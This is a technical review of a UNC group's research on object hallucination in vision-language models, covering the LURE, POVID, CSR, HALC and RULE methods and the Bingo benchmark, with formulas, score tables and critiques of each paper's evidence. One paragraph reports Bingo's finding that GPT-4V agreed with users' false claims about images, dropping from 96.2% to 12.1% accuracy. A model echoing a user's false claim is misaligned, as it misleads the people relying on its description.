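# Huaxiu Yao's view of alignment as a route to reducing hallucination

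## Yao's early work on why vision-language models hallucinate (2023)

Huaxiu Yao is a machine-learning researcher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) who works on models that take in both images and text. Since 2023 his group has studied why these models describe things that are not in the picture, a problem known as hallucination. The group came to attribute it to a poor match between the part of the model that handles the image and the part that writes the words. To reduce it, they came to favour a method from alignment research, training the model on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Yao's UNC faculty profile, *Huaxiu Yao*, lists a 2021 doctorate from Pennsylvania State University and a postdoctoral post at Stanford with Chelsea Finn. UNC now lists him as an assistant professor in its new School of Data and Information Sciences.

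Yao wrote very little of this alone. Both of the group's 2023 papers list Yiyang Zhou and Chenhang Cui, then remote interns at UNC, as joint first authors and Yao last, the usual place for the senior researcher in machine-learning papers. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, name him as corresponding author and note that a coin flip decided the order of the first two names. This is good evidence that Yao supervised the work and stands behind it, but weak evidence of who had which idea. In the abstract of an April 2025 talk, *Advancing Alignment in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yao (2025) described alignment as essential to both performance and trustworthiness, and proposed to achieve it through reliable reward models (models that score answers) and better preference data. He does not mention hallucination in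 the abstract. Yao has therefore expressed general confidence in alignment in his own name, but the narrower claim that it reduces hallucination comes from the joint papers.

### How the models work, and two meanings of "alignment"

A vision-language model joins an image encoder and a language model that developers usually train separately. A final round of training on pictures with matching text fits the parts together. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that represent its contents, and a connecting layer converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next token, given the picture, the question and the text so far.

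Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to that fitting. In their account, a model can hallucinate even when the encoder has captured the image well and the language model is factually reliable. The language model has learned from vast amounts of text which words go together, such as forks and knives, and nothing in the design guarantees that the evidence from the image will outweigh those patterns. When it does not, the model produces the likely word instead of the true one. Fu (2025) reports a finding in *Closing the Modality Gap* that points the same way. Models did much worse on a task presented as an image than on the identical task presented as text. A weak encoder would also produce that gap, so the finding does not settle where the fault lies. The problem outlasted the models of 2023, and TWIML AI's *Why Vision Language Models Ignore What They See with Munawar Hayat* (2025), an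 interview with a Qualcomm researcher, presents it as a persistent challenge.

"Alignment" has two meanings in this literature. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment*, use it for the match between visual and textual representations, so that the numbers representing a photographed dog are close to those representing the word "dog". In work on making language models behave as people want, it refers to a training procedure called preference tuning. Developers collect pairs of answers, mark one in each pair as preferred, and train the model to make the preferred one more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, a study from Apple, connects the two meanings by giving closer agreement between answers and image as a primary objective of preference training. Yao's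 group makes the same connection by using preference tuning to improve the match between visual and textual representations, though whether tuning has this effect is an empirical question.

### Counting hallucinations

Two tests recur throughout the group's papers. One is CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects annotators have labelled in the image. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption names a dog, a ball, a bench, a tree and a kite, but there is no kite, CHAIR-I is 20% and CHAIR-S is 100%. Adding a second caption that names five objects, all present, lowers CHAIR-I to 10% and CHAIR-S to 50%.

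Lower is better on both, but the measure is narrow. Its standard form covers 80 types of object in COCO, a large set of labelled photographs, and it misses a wrong colour or a false claim about who is holding what. It also favours models that name fewer objects, since they have fewer chances to be wrong.

POPE uses yes-or-no questions instead ("Is there a fork in the image?"). Half the questions concern objects that are not in the image, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. These absent objects are of three kinds: random objects, objects that are common across the dataset, and "adversarial" objects that often appear alongside what the image shows. The adversarial questions are the hardest for a model that relies on learned associations.

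### LURE: repairing the caption afterwards

The group's first method for reducing hallucination, from October 2023, did not use preference tuning. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) identified three statistical patterns associated with hallucinated objects, gave each a score, and built a tool called LURE around them.

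Co-occurrence is the tendency of objects to appear together in descriptions. For two objects a and b, the score is |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / (|S(a)| + |S(b)|), where S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a. If 100 descriptions mention grass, 100 mention sky and 60 mention both, the pair scores 60/200, or 0.3. A caption's total is the sum of the scores for each hallucinated object paired with every other object in the caption. Uncertainty is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the object's name when it wrote it. Position is the name's place in the text divided by the text's length, so the 90th word of 100 scores 0.9.

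Hallucinated objects tended to have high uncertainty and to appear late in the text. In one example of this uncertainty, MiniGPT-4, an open model of the time, was describing people around a table and wrongly wrote "window" after assigning "book" a probability of 0.17 and "window" 0.15. Zhou and colleagues suggested that hallucinations appear late because early errors accumulate and make the rest of the description less accurate. The pattern also held in short captions and on two other image collections.

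The evidence on co-occurrence is weaker than it looks. Captions with hallucinations had higher scores than captions without, but the formula as printed sums only over hallucinated objects, so a caption without any automatically scores zero. The supporting theorem, which concerns a simplified model with two objects, states that training on data where the two appear together less often lowers the error on the second. The proof derives an error of Φ(−ρA / √(ρ²A + 2ρd/N)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, ρ the share of samples containing both objects, A the strength of the signal, d the number of dimensions and N the sample size. It then asserts that this error rises with ρ. But dividing top and bottom by ρ gives Φ(−A / √(A + 2d/(Nρ))), which falls as ρ rises. This contradicts the theorem, so the case for co-occurrence has to rest on experiments.

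LURE is a second vision-language model, trained as a reviser. Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 images with good captions and used GPT-3.5 to corrupt the captions by adding objects that would plausibly be in the scene. For example, a caption about a man with a red umbrella on a rainy pavement gained cars with their headlights on. They replaced uncertain objects, and objects near the end of the caption, with a placeholder for "I don't know", and trained MiniGPT-4 to recover the original caption from the image and the altered caption. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. In use, any model can write the description. The same rules replace suspect words with placeholders, and the reviser uses the image to fill in, replace or delete them.

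The tests covered six open models on 5,000 COCO images. All figures are percentages.

| Model | CHAIR-S, original | CHAIR-S, with LURE | CHAIR-I, original | CHAIR-I, with LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8 | 19.7 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA | 54.0 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| MMGPT | 56.6 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8 | 35.3 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 5.4 |
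| InstructBLIP | 40.0 | 21.0 | 8.2 | 5.1 |

The reviser cut selectively. On average, it removed 56% of the hallucinated objects and only 1.6% of the correct ones, though the descriptions did get somewhat shorter. Human judges also ranked LURE's captions best for all six models. It is less clear how much the three factors contributed. When Zhou and colleagues removed them one at a time, CHAIR-S for MiniGPT-4 rose from 19.7% to between 21.2% and 22.6%, still well below the original 26.8%. A much cruder method, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote the caption to agree with a short description from another vision model, lowered mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR-S from 71.2% to 22.0%. Much of the improvement seems to come from a second look at the image, whichever model does it.

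The POPE results support that reading. LLaVA on its own answered yes to nearly everything and scored about 50%. On one dataset, A-OKVQA, accuracy on the random questions rose from 50.2% to 83.7% when the prompt included a description that LURE had corrected. But LLaVA's own uncorrected description raised accuracy to 74.9%, so about three quarters of the gain came from having any description in the prompt.

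LURE corrects the text after the model has written it but doesn't change the model, so the model will make the same mistakes on the next image and the reviser has to run every time. Zhou and colleagues also tried training the captioning model itself, fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 on the reviser's data. CHAIR-S got worse, rising from 26.8% to 31.0%, and CHAIR-I barely changed. Because this was ordinary fine-tuning, with no dispreferred answers, the result isn't evidence against preference tuning, but it does show that more training on good captions was not enough.

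### Bingo: when prior knowledge beats the picture

LURE dealt with captions that mention objects not in the image. A month later, in November, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied a more direct conflict between what a model has learned and what it is shown, in *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*. They tested GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, on their benchmark, Bingo, which paired images with questions. Human annotators marked the model's answers right or wrong.

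The tests most relevant to the later argument used images altered to contradict common knowledge. One showed Little Red Riding Hood as a boy, and another showed the solar system without Saturn. GPT-4V called the boy a girl and described Saturn as if it were there. It answered 90.6% of questions correctly when the images agreed with common knowledge and 9.4% when they did not. Cui and colleagues attributed 93.1% of the errors on the altered images to prior knowledge overriding the image.

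Bingo was built around 190 known failures of GPT-4V, with 131 successes for comparison, so the low score partly reflects the choice of images and these are not general error rates. The sample is also small, with only 64 images in this category. The percentages fit an even split in which GPT-4V got 29 of 32 ordinary images right but only 3 of 32 altered ones, with 27 of the 29 errors attributed to prior knowledge. Accuracy also fell on the altered images for LLaVA-1.5, from 37.5% to 12.5%, and for Google's Bard, from 75.0% to 18.8%.

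The 93.1% is also hard to interpret because, when an image departs from the familiar version in one detail, a wrong answer about that detail will nearly always match the familiar version. The encoder may have passed on the information that Saturn was missing and the language model did not use it, or the encoder may have failed to detect the gap and the language model filled it in. Both errors produce the same answer, but only the first is clearly a case of learned text patterns overriding what the image shows, which is the problem the group later set out to correct.

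Cui and colleagues tried two remedies that needed no training. The first was to tell GPT-4V that its answer was wrong and ask it to look again. This removed about 17% of the errors and raised accuracy on the altered images from 9.4% to 28.6%. The method is limited because the person asking must already know that the answer is wrong, and when a question has only two possible answers, rejecting one reveals the other. The second remedy was to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Accuracy stayed at 9.4% on the altered images. It improved on images from outside the West, where GPT-4V was weak, but hardly at all elsewhere. The researchers' explanation was that step-by-step prompting helps with reasoning in language, while the difficulty here may lie in vision.

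Bingo also tested what happens when the user makes a false claim about the image. In one example, an image of two squares of the same colour came with a claim that the colours were the same, or that they were different, and a request for GPT-4V to confirm it. GPT-4V's accuracy was 96.2% without a misleading claim and 12.1% with one. Cui and colleagues compared this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, and suggested that too much focus on preference learning might be the cause. They did not test this explanation. They also noted that the problem had shrunk in newer text-only models such as GPT-4. Those models had also been through preference training, which counts somewhat against the explanation.

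Three months later, much the same team proposed preference tuning as a remedy for hallucination. In the February 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues cited Bingo for the claim that models put stereotypes from their text training ahead of the image, and treated hallucination as an alignment problem. The suspicion and the proposal can both be right, because preference tuning strengthens whatever the preferred answers have in common. If annotators favour agreeable replies, the model learns to agree. For preference tuning to reduce hallucination, the preferred answer in each pair has to be the one that fits the image.

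## Treating hallucination with preference tuning and image-based rewards (2024)

Zhou and colleagues built that requirement into POVID, a training method they released in February 2024. They view hallucination as an alignment problem, claiming that preference tuning reduces hallucination and that it does so by making the model rely more on the image. These claims need separate evidence, because a model could also hallucinate less by naming fewer objects.

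### Direct preference optimization

POVID uses direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two of them, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, are also authors of the POVID paper. The older procedure trains a separate reward model on the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under that objective already contains the reward. For an answer y to a question x, the reward equals β log(π(y|x) / πref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on x. That term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so no separate reward model is needed. The loss for one pair is

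L = −log σ( β log[πθ(yw|x) / πref(yw|x)] − β log[πθ(yl|x) / πref(yl|x)] )

Here x is the image and the question, yw is the preferred answer, and yl is the dispreferred one. πθ is the probability under the model in training, and πref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

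Suppose a photograph shows a knife and a plate, the preferred answer names both, and the dispreferred answer names a knife and a fork. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Training then doubles the probability of the plate answer and halves that of the fork answer. With β = 1, the expression in brackets becomes log 4, σ(log 4) is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.223. The pair's weight in the next update also falls, from 0.5 to 0.2, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

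The loss would also be 0.223 if the plate answer became half as likely and the fork answer an eighth as likely. DPO widens the gap between the answers but doesn't guarantee that the true one becomes more probable.

### POVID: a reference answer against manufactured errors

In ordinary preference data, models write both answers and a person or another model picks the better one. When the question is about a picture, both answers may be wrong, and training then teaches the model to prefer one hallucination over another. POVID avoids this by taking the preferred answers from an existing dataset and generating only the bad ones. Zhou and colleagues sampled 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, including captions, simple questions and reasoning problems.

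They call these reference answers ground truth, which is too strong. Haotian Liu and the other developers of LLaVA had produced the dataset by giving a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and object positions for each image. GPT-4 never saw the images, so it could add details that nobody had checked. LLaVA had also already trained on this dataset, so the preferred answers taught it little that was new. The useful information was mostly in how they differed from the bad answers.

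GPT-4V wrote one set of bad answers by inserting plausible errors into the reference answers. For captions, the instructions suggested adding objects that often appear in such scenes (the co-occurrence pattern from LURE), misstating numbers or relationships, and changing attributes such as colour. One reference caption describes two men in a small boat with a television on board, and GPT-4V's version adds fishing poles. For reasoning problems, GPT-4V put errors into the reasoning, even where the final answer stayed correct.

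The other set of bad answers came from the model's own predictions. POVID adds random noise to the picture, but not so much that a person could no longer recognise it. At each position, the model receives the noised picture and the reference answer up to that point, and its most likely next word goes into the bad answer. The result matches the reference except where the noise has changed the prediction. In the paper's example, the picture shows a knife and a plate, and the model has to continue a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than "plate". With heavy noise, the top choice is "pixel", because the noise dominates the picture. POVID regenerates the bad answers throughout training because the model's predictions change as it learns.

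Both kinds enter one loss:

L = −log σ( α log[πθ(yw|x) / πref(yw|x)] − β₁ log[πθ(yt|x) / πref(yt|x)] − β₂ log[πθ(yn|x′) / πref(yn|x′)] )

In this formula, yt is GPT-4V's altered answer, x′ is the noised picture, and yn is the answer elicited by the noise. The last term makes "fork" less likely given the noised picture, so any benefit on clear pictures depends on the effect of this training carrying over to them. Much of yn consists of correct words. The loss raises their probability given the clear picture and lowers it given the noised one, which in principle should reward reliance on the image.

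Zhou and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, first on GPT-4V's errors alone and then with the full loss. CHAIR-S fell from 66.8% to 31.8% and CHAIR-I from 12.7% to 5.4%. They also tuned the same model with DPO on three other teams' preference data. The best of these, RLHF-V, which uses people's corrections of hallucinated passages, reached a CHAIR-S of 44.6%. POVID raised POPE accuracy only from 85.90% to 86.90%, a modest gain for a method aimed at learned associations, which POPE's adversarial questions test.

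In POVID, GPT-4V's errors reduced hallucination more than the noised images did, though the noised images were the part aimed most directly at making the model rely on the image. Used alone, GPT-4V's errors brought CHAIR-S down to 39.6%, against 50.4% for the noised images alone. Zhou and colleagues write that the noise helped on every benchmark, but on its own it slightly lowered POPE, to 85.19%.

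### CSR: letting the model propose and score its own answers

In May 2024 the group proposed CSR, a method that does not use GPT-4V. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* that errors written by an outside model are too easy for the model in training to recognise, so it learns little from rejecting them. CSR instead has the model write both the preferred and the rejected answer. A model that neglects the image when writing may also neglect it when judging which answer is better, so CSR adds a score from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching pictures and texts similar representations.

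For each picture and prompt, the model writes several candidate first sentences. CSR gives each sentence s two scores. R_T is the probability the model assigned to the sentence, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. R_I is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of the picture and the sentence, with negative values set to zero. The combined score is

R(s) = λ R_I(s) + (1 − λ) R_T(s), with λ = 0.9.

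CSR keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences, has the model continue from each, and repeats this until the answers are complete. It then adds up each answer's sentence scores and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the answer with the highest total over the one with the lowest. The main experiments ran three rounds on the same set of about 13,000 images and prompts, with each round starting from the model the previous round produced.

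In an example with two candidate sentences for the knife and plate picture, the true one has a cosine similarity of 0.28 and a probability of 0.02. The false one, which mentions a fork, has a similarity of 0.25 but a probability of 0.05. With similarity multiplied by 100, their scores are 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 25.202 and 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 22.505, so the true sentence ranks higher.

The example also shows that CSR's formula, taken literally, ranks sentences almost entirely by CLIP. R_T runs from 0 to 1 and R_I from 0 to 100, so the model's own probability can never contribute more than 0.1 to the total. Zhou and colleagues mention no rescaling, but the average rewards they report are close to 0.5, far below what the formula would normally give, so the actual calculation was probably different. The printed formula also favours answers with more sentences, because each sentence can only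 add to the total.

A theorem in the paper supports adding the image score, under strong assumptions. It treats pictures, texts and answers as vectors related by linear formulas plus noise, with unlimited data, and assumes that the correct answer depends mainly on the image while the model's answers depend mainly on the text. Under these assumptions, giving the image score some positive weight produces better answers than giving it none. In the method section, λ = 1 means using only the image score, while in the theorem it means leaving that score out, an inconsistency that is easy to correct. The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes the group's diagnosis that models neglect the image. It shows that more attention to the image would help such a model, but not that real models hallucinate for that reason.

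### How much the image score contributed

If the image score is what reduces hallucination, CSR should do much better than self-rewarding without it. The paper includes such a comparison, using a method that Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had developed for text models. LLaVA writes two answers, a prompt asks it which is better, and DPO trains on its choice. These are the CHAIR-S results, in percent:

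| Model | Original | Plain self-rewarding | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 48.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |

On the smaller model, plain self-rewarding achieved 24.8 points of the 27.8-point improvement. The remaining 3 points are 15 of the 500 captions tested, a difference that could be chance. On the larger model, CSR's advantage over plain self-rewarding was 9 points, nearly half of the total improvement, which is harder to attribute to chance.

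Zhou and colleagues also ran CSR with each score alone. Averaged across all their benchmarks, the 7B model rose from 66.6 to 68.5 with only the model's probability, 67.5 with only CLIP, and 72.4 with both. The 13B model started at 68.1 and reached 68.1, 69.2 and 72.0 in the same three settings. The combination clearly beat either score alone, but this average is a poor measure of hallucination in particular because it mixes CHAIR with tests of science questions and general reasoning. The probability-only version also differs from plain self-rewarding, whose published 7B scores average about 70.3 by the same calculation.

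The most direct evidence that the image score improves CSR's choice of answers comes from varying the score's weight. On the 7B model, hallucinations fell as the weight rose, with CHAIR-S at 40.8% for a weight of 0.1, 28.2% for 0.5 and 21.0% for 0.9. But plain self-rewarding, which doesn't use the CLIP score, also greatly reduced hallucinations. Its CHAIR-S was 24.0%, lower than CSR's 28.2% with equal weights.

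### Attention maps and swapped images

Both papers present attention maps as evidence that the tuned models rely more on the image. Attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes to calculating the next word. The POVID paper includes maps for a caption of a man brushing a cat's teeth and a question about a fruit knife, and the CSR paper includes them for a picture of a bus. In each case, the tuned model gave more weight to the image. However, a few chosen examples can't establish a general change, and part of the input can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer much.

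A more direct test is to change the picture. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, did this with the published versions of POVID and CSR, the latter after two rounds of training. Lee took captions that the original LLaVA had written for 500 images and measured how each tuned model changed the probability of every object word. Both models lowered the probability of hallucinated objects relative to correct ones, by 0.42 for POVID and 0.32 for CSR on a logarithmic scale. Lee then repeated the measurement with the wrong picture. The difference should have shrunk if the models were checking objects against the image, but it grew to 1.04 for POVID and 0.51 for CSR.

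In RLAIF-V, another team's preference-tuned LLaVA, the difference fell from 4.21 to 0.85, as the theory predicts. Preference tuning can therefore make a model depend more on the image, but Lee found no sign that POVID or CSR had done so. They plausibly learned which object words tend to be wrong in captions of this kind, which is a text pattern. The test used only captions written by the original model, so it doesn't rule out an effect on the captions the tuned models write.

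### Fewer objects rather than shorter captions

A model can lower its CHAIR score by describing less, so shorter captions could explain CSR's improvement. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, lowered CHAIR by intervening on parts of LLaVA's attention mechanism, but average caption length also fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words. Length explains CSR's results less easily, because over three rounds the 7B model's average caption length fell only from 89.0 to 83.3, and the 13B model's rose from 89.7 to 107.8 while its CHAIR-S fell by 20 points.

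However, CSR's captions left out more of the objects in the images. Lee measured recall, the share of those objects that the captions mention, at 80.5% for the original 7B model and 66.0% for CSR. CSR's captions averaged 75 words against the original's 90, but the number of kinds of object they named fell proportionally more, from 3.2 to 2.2.

To see how much of the improvement this could explain, Lee made the original model stop earlier by raising the score of the token that ends a caption until the model's recall matched CSR's. This lowered CHAIR-I from 14.4% to 6.8% without any training, compared with 5.5% for CSR. Lee estimates that early stopping reproduced 86% of CSR's gain, and 74% on a second set of 500 images. On CHAIR-S, the original model with early stopping did slightly better than CSR, at 20.0% against 21.0%.

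When Lee pushed CSR to write more, it mostly repeated objects it had already named and recovered only 4% of the lost recall, so it had not simply learned to stop sooner. It appears to have become more selective about which objects it mentions and slightly more accurate (by 1.3 to 2.5 points of CHAIR-I at equal recall). Whether fewer errors are worth the lost recall depends on the use. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CHAIR, noted evidence that people differ in whether they prefer coverage or correctness. A blind user may want to hear about everything in a room, while a doctor may prefer a shorter report with no false findings.

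### Conflicting scores for the same models

The two 2024 papers also report conflicting results for POVID on LLaVA-1.5 7B. It easily beats RLHF-V on CHAIR-S in the first paper but loses to it in the second.

| Training | CHAIR-S, POVID paper | CHAIR-S, CSR paper | CHAIR-I, POVID paper | CHAIR-I, CSR paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 48.8 | 12.7 | 14.9 |
| VLFeedback | 56.3 | 40.3 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
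| Human preferences | 54.0 | 38.7 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| RLHF-V | 44.6 | 29.7 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| POVID | 31.8 | 35.2 | 5.4 | 8.3 |

Zhou and colleagues write in the CSR paper that most of its comparison scores came from the POVID paper. The POPE scores are identical in the two papers, but the CHAIR scores differ, so the CHAIR scores must come from a different test. The team used 500 random COCO images for CSR. The POVID paper doesn't give the number of images or the prompt.

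Such settings can affect scores a great deal. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), changing only the prompt lowered the CHAIR-S of InstructBLIP, another open model, from 59.1% to 45.1%. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports separate results for limits of 64 and 512 tokens because the scores depend so heavily on length. A different prompt or limit could explain why the untrained model scored 18 points lower in the second paper, but it is harder to see why the three rival methods improved by about 15 points each while POVID got worse. Some of the confusion may come from a clerical error, because POVID's ablation table gives the untrained model the same scores on four general benchmarks that the main results table gives VLFeedback.

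Lee's tests support the CSR figures better than the POVID ones. The published CSR model had a CHAIR-S of 21.0%, close to the 23.0% that Zhou and colleagues reported after two rounds. The published POVID model scored 58.0%, worse than the original LLaVA's 47.2%. Its CHAIR-I was slightly lower than LLaVA's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Lee used a single prompt, and the published POVID weights may not be the ones used for the 2024 results. Even so, POVID's reported drop from 66.8% to 31.8% is weak evidence for the group's view until someone reproduces it.

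## How this differs from decoding and retrieval fixes (2024 and 2025)

While the group was developing POVID and CSR, Yao also worked on two other ways to reduce hallucination, decoding fixes and retrieval. A decoding fix changes how the model picks each word without changing its weights. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. Preference tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects every later answer.

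| Approach | What it changes | Work beforehand | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding fix | Choice of the next word | Little | Several predictions for some words |
| Retrieval | The input | Collecting documents, training a search model | A search and a longer prompt |
| Preference tuning | The weights | Building answer pairs, hours of training | None |

The training takes fairly little compute. Zhou and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one graphics processor to tune the 7B LLaVA-1.5 with CSR, and 5 hours for the 13B version. The POVID paper gives a training time of 6 hours in the main text but 20 hours in the appendix.

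The group objects that decoding fixes do not train the model to match text to image. In the POVID paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote that such fixes "often fail to directly guide" models to do this, and they made the same complaint about tools that correct finished text, including their own LURE. The CSR paper repeats the point. The description is accurate, but a user who wants fewer false objects has no reason to care whether the correction happens in training or afterward. The objection matters only if tuning makes models rely more on the image, and Lee found no sign of that in POVID or CSR when testing them with swapped pictures.

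### HALC: a second look at part of the image

In March 2024, a month after POVID, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed a decoding fix in *HALC*. Yao was the fourth of six authors, and the two joint first authors were at the University of Chicago, so the paper is weaker evidence of his views than the papers on which he is the senior author.

Chen and colleagues suggest that writing one word at a time may be a fundamental cause of hallucination. Each new word adds to the text the model works from while the image stays the same, so the text gains influence as the answer grows. This fits LURE's finding that false objects tend to appear late. The POVID paper instead attributes hallucination to a poor fit between the image encoder and the language model, left by the training that joined them. Both accounts can be true, but the first calls for correction during writing and the second for more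 training.

In the paper's main example, a man on a beach is holding a clock and the model is about to write "surfboard". HALC lets the model choose each word as usual, then rechecks prepositions and content words such as nouns and verbs. A separate detection model looks for the part of the image that best fits the word, and often finds a useful region even when the word is wrong. HALC then takes four crops around that region, each 60% wider and taller than the one before, and has the model predict the word again from each crop.

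The right word tends to become much more likely at one particular crop size, while wrong words change less. HALC therefore compares the crops in pairs. For crops i and j, a word's new score is

(1 + α) fᵢ − α fⱼ

where f is the model's raw score for the word given that crop, and α is 0.05. Suppose "clock" scores 5.0 on one crop and 2.0 on another, and "surfboard" scores 5.1 and 5.0. On the first crop alone, "surfboard" wins. After the comparison "clock" has 1.05 × 5.0 − 0.05 × 2.0 = 5.15 and "surfboard" has 5.105, so "clock" wins. With α this small, the comparison mostly settles near ties.

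Either crop in a pair could be the better one, so HALC runs each comparison in both directions. It was designed to use only the pairs whose predictions differ most, but four crops make only six pairs, and the published settings keep all six. Comparing these in both directions gives up to 12 candidate words. BLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, compares each possible continuation with the whole image, and HALC keeps the best.

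CSR, which followed HALC by two months, also searches over continuations and scores them against the image, but it uses the results as training pairs rather than to guide decoding. Zhaorun Chen, one of HALC's joint first authors, also co-wrote CSR.

Chen and colleagues tested HALC on captions for 500 COCO images. The table compares it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. All figures are percentages.

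| Model | CHAIR-S, greedy | CHAIR-S, HALC | CHAIR-I, greedy | CHAIR-I, HALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.9 | 17.8 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.8 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 8.3 | 7.4 |

These scores can't be compared with CSR's. Untuned LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 20.8% in the HALC paper and 48.8% in the CSR paper. The difference is probably due in large part to the 64-token limit on captions in HALC's tests. The gains on POPE were smaller. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the random and popular questions and by 2 points, to 56.0%, on the adversarial ones.

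Finding the right region seems to matter less than HALC's design suggests. In a separate test, CHAIR-S was 22.0% when HALC started from the detected region, 23.9% when it always started from the centre of the image, and 27.8% when it started from the whole image. Keeping one continuation instead of two made a bigger difference, raising CHAIR-S from 22.0% to 36.0%.

In the paper, an ideal crop removed over 84.5% of the observed errors. Chen and colleagues wrote questions likely to make a model hallucinate about 110 images. For each error, they searched through crops until the model gave the right answer. The search succeeded for 54.0% of the questions, and hand-picked crops brought the total to 84.5%. This is an upper limit, because choosing the crop required knowing the answer, and trying enough crops will sometimes produce the right word by luck.

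The result shows that models can often answer correctly from the same picture, but it is less clear why they got it wrong before. A crop removes distracting context, but it also gives the encoder a closer view, so the original error could have come from the encoder missing visual detail rather than from learned text patterns.

Chen and colleagues estimate that HALC takes 2.4 times as long as greedy decoding, or 1.35 times if the model processes the crops in parallel. They assume that HALC rechecks 35% of words, a share that excludes prepositions, and they don't count the time BLIP takes. The user waits longer for every answer.

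### RULE: when a retrieved report misleads the model

Looking more closely at an X-ray will not help a model that lacks the medical knowledge to interpret it, but retrieval can supply some of that knowledge. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, July 2024), with Yao as senior author, combined retrieval with preference tuning for medical images. The study used LLaVA-Med-1.5, a version of LLaVA adapted to biomedicine, and three collections of images with doctors' reports. IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, and Harvard-FairVLMed contains photographs of the back of the eye. GPT-4 turned the reports into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lung nodule is present.

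For each new image, RULE finds the reports that match it best and adds them to the prompt. These reports describe other images, so they may be a good guide to what such images usually show but can be wrong about this one.

RULE uses a statistical test to choose how many reports to retrieve, since too few may leave out what the model needs and too many bring in irrelevant findings. For each candidate number k, it measures the model's error rate on a set of questions with known answers. It then calculates a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the highest acceptable level, α. It accepts k if the p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted k then has a true error rate no higher than α.

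Suppose there are 500 questions, five candidate values of k, an error limit of 20% and a δ of 10%, so the p-value must be 0.02 or less. An observed error rate of 15% passes easily. A rate of 18% is under the limit but fails because its p-value is about 0.39. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble those in the test, which may not be true at another hospital.

A bad report can still mislead the model even when k is well chosen. Xia and colleagues found that cases in which the model was right without retrieval and wrong with it made up 47.4% of all errors on each of IU-Xray and FairVLMed, and 58.7% on MIMIC-CXR. RULE uses such cases as training data for DPO, with the correct answer as the preferred response and the wrong answer given with retrieval as the dispreferred one.

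The table gives accuracy in percent, with LLaVA-Med-1.5 as the base model. DoLa, OPERA and VCD are decoding fixes by other teams. Beam search keeps several possible continuations instead of one.

| Method | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
| Greedy decoding | 76.88 | 78.32 | 82.54 |
| Beam search | 76.91 | 80.93 | 81.56 |
| DoLa | 78.00 | 76.87 | 81.35 |
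| OPERA | 70.59 | 71.41 | 69.34 |
| VCD | 68.99 | 65.88 | 70.89 |
| RULE | 87.84 | 87.12 | 83.92 |

RULE came first on all three datasets, but on MIMIC-CXR it beat greedy decoding by only 1.4 points. Xia and colleagues attribute its weaker result there to very long reports that confuse the model. Greedy decoding gives the model no new information, yet it achieves most of RULE's gain over the base model on both MIMIC-CXR and FairVLMed.

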